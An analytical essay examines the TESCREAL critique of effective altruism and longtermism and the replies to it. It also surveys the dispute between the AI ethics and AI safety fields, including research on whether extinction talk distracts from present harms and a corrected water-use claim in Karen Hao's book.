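According to Brennan, Torres's main argument that these movements are dangerous relies on their thought experiments. Bostrom has argued that a very small reduction in the risk of extinction can outweigh the certain deaths of many people. Yudkowsky has argued that it would be better for one person to be tortured than for an unimaginably large number of people to get dust specks in their eyes. Effective altruists have discussed whether it might be right to work for an "evil" organisation and give away the salary.

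Brennan suspects that Torres is really objecting to analytic moral philosophy, which is full of repugnant cases, such as whether to save one child or ten embryos from a fire. Philosophers use these cases to find where our intuitions conflict with our principles. They rarely act on the results, as the philosophers Joshua Rust and Eric Schwitzgebel found when they studied how ethicists behave. Brennan concedes that rationalists and effective altruists are unusual in acting on some of them, and that this creates the danger, but sees little evidence that they have acted on these particular ones. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to effective altruists, has consistently advised against harmful jobs. Torres's example of an evil employer is the trading firm Jane Street, which Brennan thinks is useless at worst. One sympathetic reader disagreed slightly and put the chance that the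 firm does net harm at 5 to 30 per cent.

Bostrom's argument is an instance of Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff dominates every other consideration. Suppose that an action has one chance in a trillion of securing 10^20 future lives. The expected gain is a hundred million lives, so simple arithmetic would favour the action even if it killed a thousand people. Brennan says that philosophers in these movements mostly regard this as a paradox to be solved, and that people who worry about AI don't reason this way, because they expect dangerous AI soon and think the risk is large. An early forum reply to Torres's short book against longtermism had made the same point with numbers. Toby Ord puts the existential risk this century at one in six, and the reply's author thought that good policies might reduce existential risk by 1 to 10 per cent. A 1 per cent reduction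 in Ord's figure would lower the chance of catastrophe by about one in 600. If the catastrophe killed everyone, that would save on average about 13 million of the eight billion people alive today, without counting anyone in the future. People can dispute Ord's estimate, but this argument doesn't rely on a tiny chance of an enormous payoff.

Effective altruists call refusing to follow an argument to its strangest conclusions "getting off the crazy train". Brennan thinks everyone should get off somewhere, because a person who has concluded that genocide is justified has almost certainly made a mistake. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation (Ep. 156)* (2022), MacAskill said he gets off before the argument that even a one-in-a-trillion chance of an infinitely good heaven should outweigh everything finite. The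 host, economist Tyler Cowen, asked why he didn't get off at stop 2 instead of stop 17, and MacAskill agreed that the choice was hard.

Brennan admits that nobody has a principled answer to this, and that people in the movement get uncomfortable when the subject comes up. An outsider who wants to know whether a particular effective altruist would act on a given thought experiment therefore has to rely on that person's good sense.

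### Future people and living people

Torres writes that, for longtermists, the worst thing about an AI apocalypse would be that trillions of future people would never be born, not that eight billion people would die. This would imply that we should do everything we can to bring those future people into existence, even if that means "neglecting or harming current-day people".

Brennan answers that most of us already accept sacrifices for people who don't exist yet. Higher petrol prices hurt poor drivers now, while much of the benefit to the climate goes to later generations. The movement's funders also don't put everything into the far future. Open Philanthropy, one of the largest, takes a "portfolio" approach and funds both near-term and far-future work, since taking the easiest opportunities in many areas does more good than exhausting the most promising one. A well-fed, educated population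 without malaria is also probably better placed to deal with later dangers.

Brennan cites Ord's estimate of a one-in-a-thousand chance that climate change causes human extinction. Given that estimate, Brennan argues, someone who isn't a longtermist should perhaps give climate change somewhat more priority than it gets today, but a longtermist should "seriously consider temporarily banning airplanes". Longtermists think other threats are bigger, so they don't campaign for this. Brennan concludes that the disagreement with Torres is about facts, and that the philosophy "doesn't really enter into it". I doubt that follows, since Brennan has just drawn two very different policies from the same estimate, depending on whether one is a longtermist.

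The early forum reply took a different approach and separated longtermism from the views that Torres attacks along with it. Its author accepted many of Torres's criticisms of Bostrom, but argued that later versions of longtermism avoid them:

- **Total utilitarianism.** This is the view that the best outcome has the greatest sum of wellbeing, so that adding happy people counts as a gain. It strongly supports longtermism, but Ord's book *The Precipice* also argues from conservatism, virtue ethics and obligations to the past.
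- **Digital people.** The argument doesn't need them. If humanity stays on Earth and lasts as long as an average mammal species, there will still be trillions of future people.
- **Transhumanism.** Bostrom counts a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. Ord defines the catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's potential, and wants a "Long Reflection" before anyone decides how to use that potential. Humanity could then choose to stay human and never leave Earth.

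This works as a defence of the doctrine but is less relevant to the people who hold it. Torres can point out that Ord wrote a defence of transhumanism with Bostrom before effective altruism existed. The author also only partly answered the objection that longtermists would have to commit atrocities to prevent extinction, replying that all forms of consequentialism and some other ethical views face it too.

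### Left and right

Troy's article tied the movements to Silicon Valley's "rightward turn", and Torres's LessWrong post says that many TESCREALists are on the right and that many of those are on the far right. *Against TESCREALISM* says that 72 per cent of effective altruists are on the left or centre-left. It also objects that Troy lists Bankman-Fried among the voices merging with the right, when Bankman-Fried gave millions of dollars to Democratic politicians.

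The movement's 2024 survey, with 2,078 respondents, found much the same: 70 per cent on the left or centre-left, 11.9 per cent in the centre, 7.3 per cent libertarian and 4.5 per cent on the right. Respondents had become somewhat more moderate. One reader noticed that about 40 per cent fewer people had answered than in 2022 and suspected that leftists had quit over the movement's scandals. The survey team checked this by following individuals from one survey to the next. Leftists were no more likely than centrists to drop out of the survey, but of the 228 leftists whose later views the team knew, 61 had moved to the centre-left.

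Nobody knows how well the respondents represent the movement, but only an enormous sampling error could hide a right-wing majority. The survey does not cover the ideologies behind the other six letters of TESCREAL, for which Bentham's Bulldog offers only an impression that most members vote Democrat. A count of members also doesn't show whose money or influence matters most. Torres adds that even effective altruists who say they vote Democrat have little patience for "wokeness", and the survey's left-right scale doesn't settle whether that is true.

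### Bankman-Fried and the double-or-nothing bet

Brennan addresses Bankman-Fried's fraud in a couple of sentences, saying that effective altruists universally condemned it and that every sufficiently large movement includes people who do evil. A forum commenter found this too quick, arguing that Bankman-Fried was an influential and respected figure in the movement who committed one of the largest frauds in history, and that he probably wouldn't have done so if effective altruism hadn't existed. The commenter didn't believe in the singularity, but thought that people who do, and who are trying to build a godlike AI, deserve more scrutiny for the same reason.

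Others replied that he had the usual motives for fraud, such as overconfidence in an industry with few controls. One argued that the decisions at his companies were too irrational to have come from a moral calculation. This commenter recalled that in the last months he was making long-term investments he couldn't easily sell, which lowered the expected value even for someone indifferent to risk.

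Cowen once asked Bankman-Fried whether he would take a bet with a 51 per cent chance of doubling the world, including its future, and a 49 per cent chance of destroying everything. In July 2022, four months before Bankman-Fried's exchange FTX collapsed, Cowen told MacAskill that Bankman-Fried had said yes. The bet leaves an average of 1.02 worlds for each one staked, so a person who simply maximises expected value should accept it every time it is offered. After ten rounds, the chance that anything survives is about one in 840. Bankman-Fried's answer shows that at least one powerful effective altruist was willing, in conversation, to follow expected-value reasoning well past the point where Brennan says people stop, though it doesn't explain why he took his customers' money.

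MacAskill's answer on Conversations with Tyler was less clear. Intuitively he would refuse, and he wouldn't trade one galaxy full of bliss for an even chance of filling all 20 billion accessible galaxies. But he thought the refusal hard to justify, because it seems to require that the future we already expect is close to the greatest possible value. The original bet doesn't require this, since a person can refuse a single round as long as the second world is worth less than 96 per cent of the first. Refusing the galaxy bet is harder to justify, because it implies that one galaxy contains more than half the value of 20 billion. MacAskill added that he would need considerably better odds than 51 to 49 because he gives weight to many moral views. Cowen offered him 90 to 10, played 200 times, which leaves less than one chance in a billion of survival, and MacAskill conceded the difficulty.

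A forum member used this exchange to argue that correcting misquotations can help effective altruists only so much. Some of what Torres highlights is false or misleading, the member argued, but prominent effective altruists do say things that most people would find frightening. People won't be reassured to hear that a philosopher gives an outrageous view a 60 per cent chance of being true but doesn't endorse it. Torres's LessWrong post includes an example from Yudkowsky, who said that if sacrificing all of humanity were the only reliable way to create superintelligences that care about each other and have fun, "I would ultimately make that trade-off".

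The forum member wanted effective altruists to reject total utilitarianism more firmly in such cases. Someone who thinks that creating happy people is neutral has no reason to take Cowen's bet, because the extra people don't count as a gain and the 49 per cent chance of killing everyone remains. The member acknowledged that the arguments on the other side are "disturbingly strong". The member's objection seems to me the most serious one to the defences in this section, because it accepts their complaints about accuracy.

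### Replies aimed at Torres

Some replies attacked Torres's conduct, and Torres rejects the main one as libellous in *The “Mark Fuentes” Article Is Libelous*. Other forum members held that Torres's conduct and motives were irrelevant to whether the arguments were sound.

Brennan counters that Torres's critique comes from "a complete rejection of technological progress", citing Torres's own writing. In 2021 Torres argued that a global catastrophe is almost certain if advanced technologies keep developing at the current rate, and called on humanity "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation". In another article Torres called for an end to economic growth and to attempts to "subjugate and control" nature. Brennan replies that for most of history only half of children lived to the age of 15, that 96 per cent do now, and that premature babies and people on ventilators depend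 on controlling nature.

The quotations show that Torres was willing to consider stopping innovation altogether, a radical position with large downsides, but not that Torres rejected technology completely. Torres gave slowing down as the other option and was worried about advanced technologies, and existing ventilators would still work if new inventions stopped. Brennan allows that Torres may have overstated the view and may only want to avoid unusually risky technologies, but then argues against the most literal reading. Brennan objects when Torres treats longtermists in much the same way.

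Brennan's argument about enforcement is stronger. Torres criticises Yudkowsky for supporting a treaty that would allow military strikes on countries developing dangerous AI, even at some risk of nuclear war. But Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and Brennan asks how anyone would enforce a moratorium without some threat of force.

None of this applies to Gebru, whom Brennan mostly doesn't discuss. Her proposal that engineers build well-defined systems for stated purposes is compatible with much new technology. One forum reader who liked Brennan's essay called it a great retort to Torres, but doubted that it would work against other people who use the label, many of whom probably have stronger arguments.

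## What the exchange did to AI ethics and AI safety

In this dispute, "AI ethics" means research and advocacy focused on the present harms of AI, such as bias, surveillance and exploited labour. "AI safety" means research and advocacy focused on keeping advanced AI under control and preventing catastrophe. Gebru became known for her work in AI ethics, and many of the people she and Torres criticise work in AI safety or fund it. The two groups were on bad terms years before the term TESCREAL was coined.

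In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Prunkl and Whittlestone described a "near-term" camp that called worries about advanced AI overblown and a distraction, and a "long-term" camp, some of whose members thought the problems they worked on mattered far more than any others. They blamed part of the hostility on the labels, which conflate four questions: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. For example, an algorithm already in use might entrench inequality for generations, making it near-term in one sense and long-term in another. The labels also led people to answer arguments nobody had made. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed Bostrom's case for existential risk with a survey in which experts didn't expect superhuman AI soon, but Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on it arriving soon.

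Gebru and effective altruists were already arguing. After Torres attacked longtermism in a 2021 essay in the magazine Aeon, Gebru quoted it in a Twitter thread against AI safety. Someone on the EA Forum asked for a "kind, thoughtful response" and warned that personal attacks on a respected researcher would make the movement look bad. One effective altruist replied to Gebru, agreeing that people should also work on the harms technology does now. A forum commenter thought this conceded too much, since those harms seemed small next to global poverty, factory farming or existential risk, and wanted "a polite but firm defense". Another complained that the critics were attacking a straw man and relying on guilt by association.

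The acronym added a theory of what was wrong with the other side, tracing its project to eugenics. At Truthdig's 2023 event, Gebru said she realised only while working on the paper that effective altruists' link to eugenics was direct and not "roundabout". A researcher can work with colleagues she thinks exaggerate a distant risk, but cooperation is much harder with people whose whole project she traces to eugenics.

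### The spring of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risk, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Several researchers in AI ethics objected that the letter dwelt on speculative risks while neglecting harms the industry was already causing. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included leading AI scientists and company heads.

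Twitter arguments followed, and in June an EA Forum member wrote that the hostility came almost entirely from the ethics side. Gebru had again implied that MacAskill was a eugenicist, and the member had seen nobody in her field object. When Whittlestone, the co-author of the 2020 paper, tried to make peace, the AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell seemed confused by the idea that anyone in the field was behaving in an extreme way. Another academic had called for better relations between the two fields soon after posting a 26-tweet attack on one of them. The member concluded that ignoring critics, or answering them only with the utmost politeness, had failed. The member wanted effective altruists to call out bullying, correct misunderstandings in neighbouring fields and answer Torres publicly, and would consider legal action in the worst cases.

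The person who replied thought suing people nearly always makes you look bad. They hadn't seen much of the AI ethics crowd on Twitter and had generally disliked what they saw. This was the same member who cited MacAskill's answer on double-or-nothing bets to argue that correcting misquotations does only limited good.

The member who complained of hostility admitted to having lost their cool and asked for counter-evidence, so the complaint is one upset participant's impression of a bad week. It may still describe the tweets accurately. But people in AI ethics complain mostly about power, and the tone of tweets is a small part of their criticism.

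In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Thorin Bristow, Luke Thorburn and Diana Acosta-Navas collected the grievances of both sides. People in AI ethics see AI safety as better organised, better at recruiting students, and better at getting sympathetic people into government. They themselves have struggled for funding and attention, and some have suffered professionally for raising concerns about bias, often at companies that now advertise their interest in safety. They have also heard people in AI safety dismiss their concerns as "pet issues". The linguist Emily Bender said elites are interested in extinction because AI is unlikely to hurt them unless it hurts everyone else first. Talk of extinction is also useful to companies, because it makes their products sound powerful and turns regulators' attention to hypothetical systems instead of the ones on sale.

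The critics apply the same analysis to the debate itself. In *Resisting AI and the consolidation of power*, a podcast with Torres and others, Hendrix quoted a line that calls shaping discourse about the AI industry "itself a form of power". The line comes from the First Monday issue that carried the TESCREAL paper. On this view, a friendly invitation to cooperate doesn't help much because it doesn't change who has the money and influence. Some people in AI safety deny that the imbalance exists. They also complain that critics call their concerns a fetish or a pseudo-religion instead of giving arguments.

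It is unclear whether the TESCREAL dispute made any of this worse. In *Measuring the Machine*, her doctoral thesis at the University of Sydney, Johnson (2026) recalls that the factions "closed ranks" in 2022 and 2023 and left little room for dialogue. She works in AI ethics and took part in the arguments, so she is a good witness to the hardening, but she attributes it to rival theories of knowledge. People in AI safety tend to define intelligence by what a system does, and so take rising test scores very seriously, while people in AI ethics look at the institutions and assumptions around the system. The hardening she describes also began before the acronym was public. ChatGPT, the collapse of FTX, GPT-4, the pause letter and the extinction statement all arrived within about seven months, and any of them could have set the two sides against each other. The acronym probably made reconciliation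 harder for people who accepted the theory behind it, but that is a guess about their motives, and nobody's recollections can separate its effect from that of the other events.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

According to the distraction argument, talk of extinction uses up limited attention, money and political time, so people whom AI is already hurting get less help. *Nature* made a version of this argument in a June 2023 editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". A reply, *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), asks why we shouldn't care about both extinction and present harms.

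That reply doesn't settle the matter, since someone who cares about both still has to divide a limited budget between them. Swoboda, Uuk, Lauwaert and colleagues (2025) analyze the argument more carefully in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Critics say, for instance, that talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether the talk causes the investment, and whether more investment would distract anyone from present harms even if it did. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investors, and the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction.

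Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the argument on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three preregistered online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in all, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Some participants read five headlines with short lead texts about AI as an existential threat. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was, and how much it would matter.

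The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't lower the ratings for immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction rated AI 0.18 points more capable of causing immediate harm. One result did favour the distraction argument. In the second experiment, these readers rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.051). The larger third experiment found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, indistinguishable from zero.

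This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about bias or job losses. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, goes further and treats the distraction claim as refuted, while complaining that Hoes had described the existential worries as "sci-fi doom". But survey respondents can rate every risk highly without facing the trade-offs a foundation faces when it divides its budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, similarly argues that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

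An EA Forum post from late 2023 looked at some of those institutions. Its author worked in AI governance and was closer to the safety side. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, so talk of extinction hadn't pushed those issues out. The British government's AI Safety Summit was less reassuring, because three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. The Ford Foundation had given Gebru's institute $1 million over three years in 2021, and gave it $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, an increase from about $330,000 to $550,000 a year. Ten American foundations then promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

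So the funding continued in 2023, but it may have grown more slowly than it would have otherwise. The foundations may have given more because they feared that extinction was dominating the debate. Grants also take months to arrange, as the post acknowledges.

### How far apart the two fields are

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the separation between the two fields by studying co-authorship. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 about safety or ethics. Fewer than 10 per cent of these mixed the two vocabularies. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one community. A chain of up to five co-authorships connected 16.9 per cent of the pairs made up of one author from each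 side, compared with 21.5 per cent when they assigned the labels at random.

They describe the remaining connections as fragile because the best-connected 1 per cent of authors sit on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the communities. Shuffling the labels at random still gave a figure of 52.9 per cent, so most of the concentration comes from a few people having many co-authors rather than from the split between safety and ethics. By the same keywords, 51 per cent of the authors with two or more papers had used terms from both fields.

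Roytburg and Miller pooled all six years, so their figures can't show whether the fields moved apart after 2023. They also compared the fields with random networks, but researchers in two neighbouring specialities with no history of conflict might also collaborate less than chance would predict, simply because people write papers with colleagues who use the same methods.

Bristow and colleagues reject the idea that there are two camps. People disagree about whether AI will soon do most paid work, whether freely downloadable models are dangerous, and whether companies profit from talk of extinction, and their answers don't divide neatly into two sets. Accelerationists, open-source developers and security professionals don't belong to either camp. This is compatible with the co-authorship figures, since someone with mixed views can still write papers mostly with people from one field.

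Bristow and colleagues separate the general idea of AI safety, which almost anyone can accept, from particular versions of it that give AGI a grand role in human history. They think the TESCREAL criticism applies to those versions, so someone could accept much of it and still work on making AI safe. In September 2024, the subject was so sensitive that they withheld some of their references and the names of everyone who had given them feedback.

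### Cooperation and the water dispute

People from the two fields have cooperated when they wanted the same rule. Bristow and colleagues list open letters asking the European Union to cover general-purpose AI in its AI Act, calling for restrictions on non-consensual deepfakes, and seeking legal protection for independent researchers who test AI systems. People could sign these letters without agreeing on the probability of extinction. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI has since given both fields a venue, although Roytburg and Miller note that its call for papers still tends to put their topics in separate tracks.

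Even Torres has worked with an effective altruist, Nathan Young, on a holiday fundraiser. The fundraiser was apparently for GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to people in poverty. On the EA Forum, one member hoped it would make Torres's readers curious about effective giving, while another thought it lent Torres legitimacy and mostly took donations from other causes the movement supports.

A dispute in late 2025 began with more hostility but ended rather well. The journalist Karen Hao wrote in *Empire of AI*, her book about OpenAI, that a proposed Google data centre in Chile could use more than a thousand times as much water as the 88,000 residents of Cerrillos, near Santiago. Andy Masley, whom WIRED (2025) describes as the head of an effective altruism organisation in Washington, noticed that this implied each resident used about 0.2 litres a day, a tenth of what an adult needs to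 drink. He suspected that someone had confused litres with cubic metres.

*Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* (Masley, 2025) put the error at a factor of 4,500. The unit error accounts for a factor of 1,000. Most of the rest comes from Masley's assumption that the data centre would use only about a fifth of its permitted maximum, as Google's data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, had done.

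Hao sent Masley her source, and he thanked her and explained why it confirmed his criticism. On 17 December Hao (2025) published a correction that credited him. The Chilean government document had labelled cubic metres as litres, so the true ratio was 1.045, not 1,045. She took responsibility for not checking whether the number made sense. She kept Google's maximum figure, because the data centre was only a proposal and companies can ask for more water later, as Amazon did in Spain. She also changed "consume" to "use" in a projection of AI's worldwide water use. Masley had pressed this distinction because about 90 per cent of that water returns to its source. The next day he praised her directness but noted that they still disagreed about some of the background.

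Others took longer to drop the subject. In July 2026 the Carnegie Endowment promoted a podcast by Bateman and Masley (2026) as explaining why a bestselling book had overestimated "AI's water use by one thousand times". The book's mistaken figure compared one planned data centre with one town, and Hao had corrected it seven months earlier.
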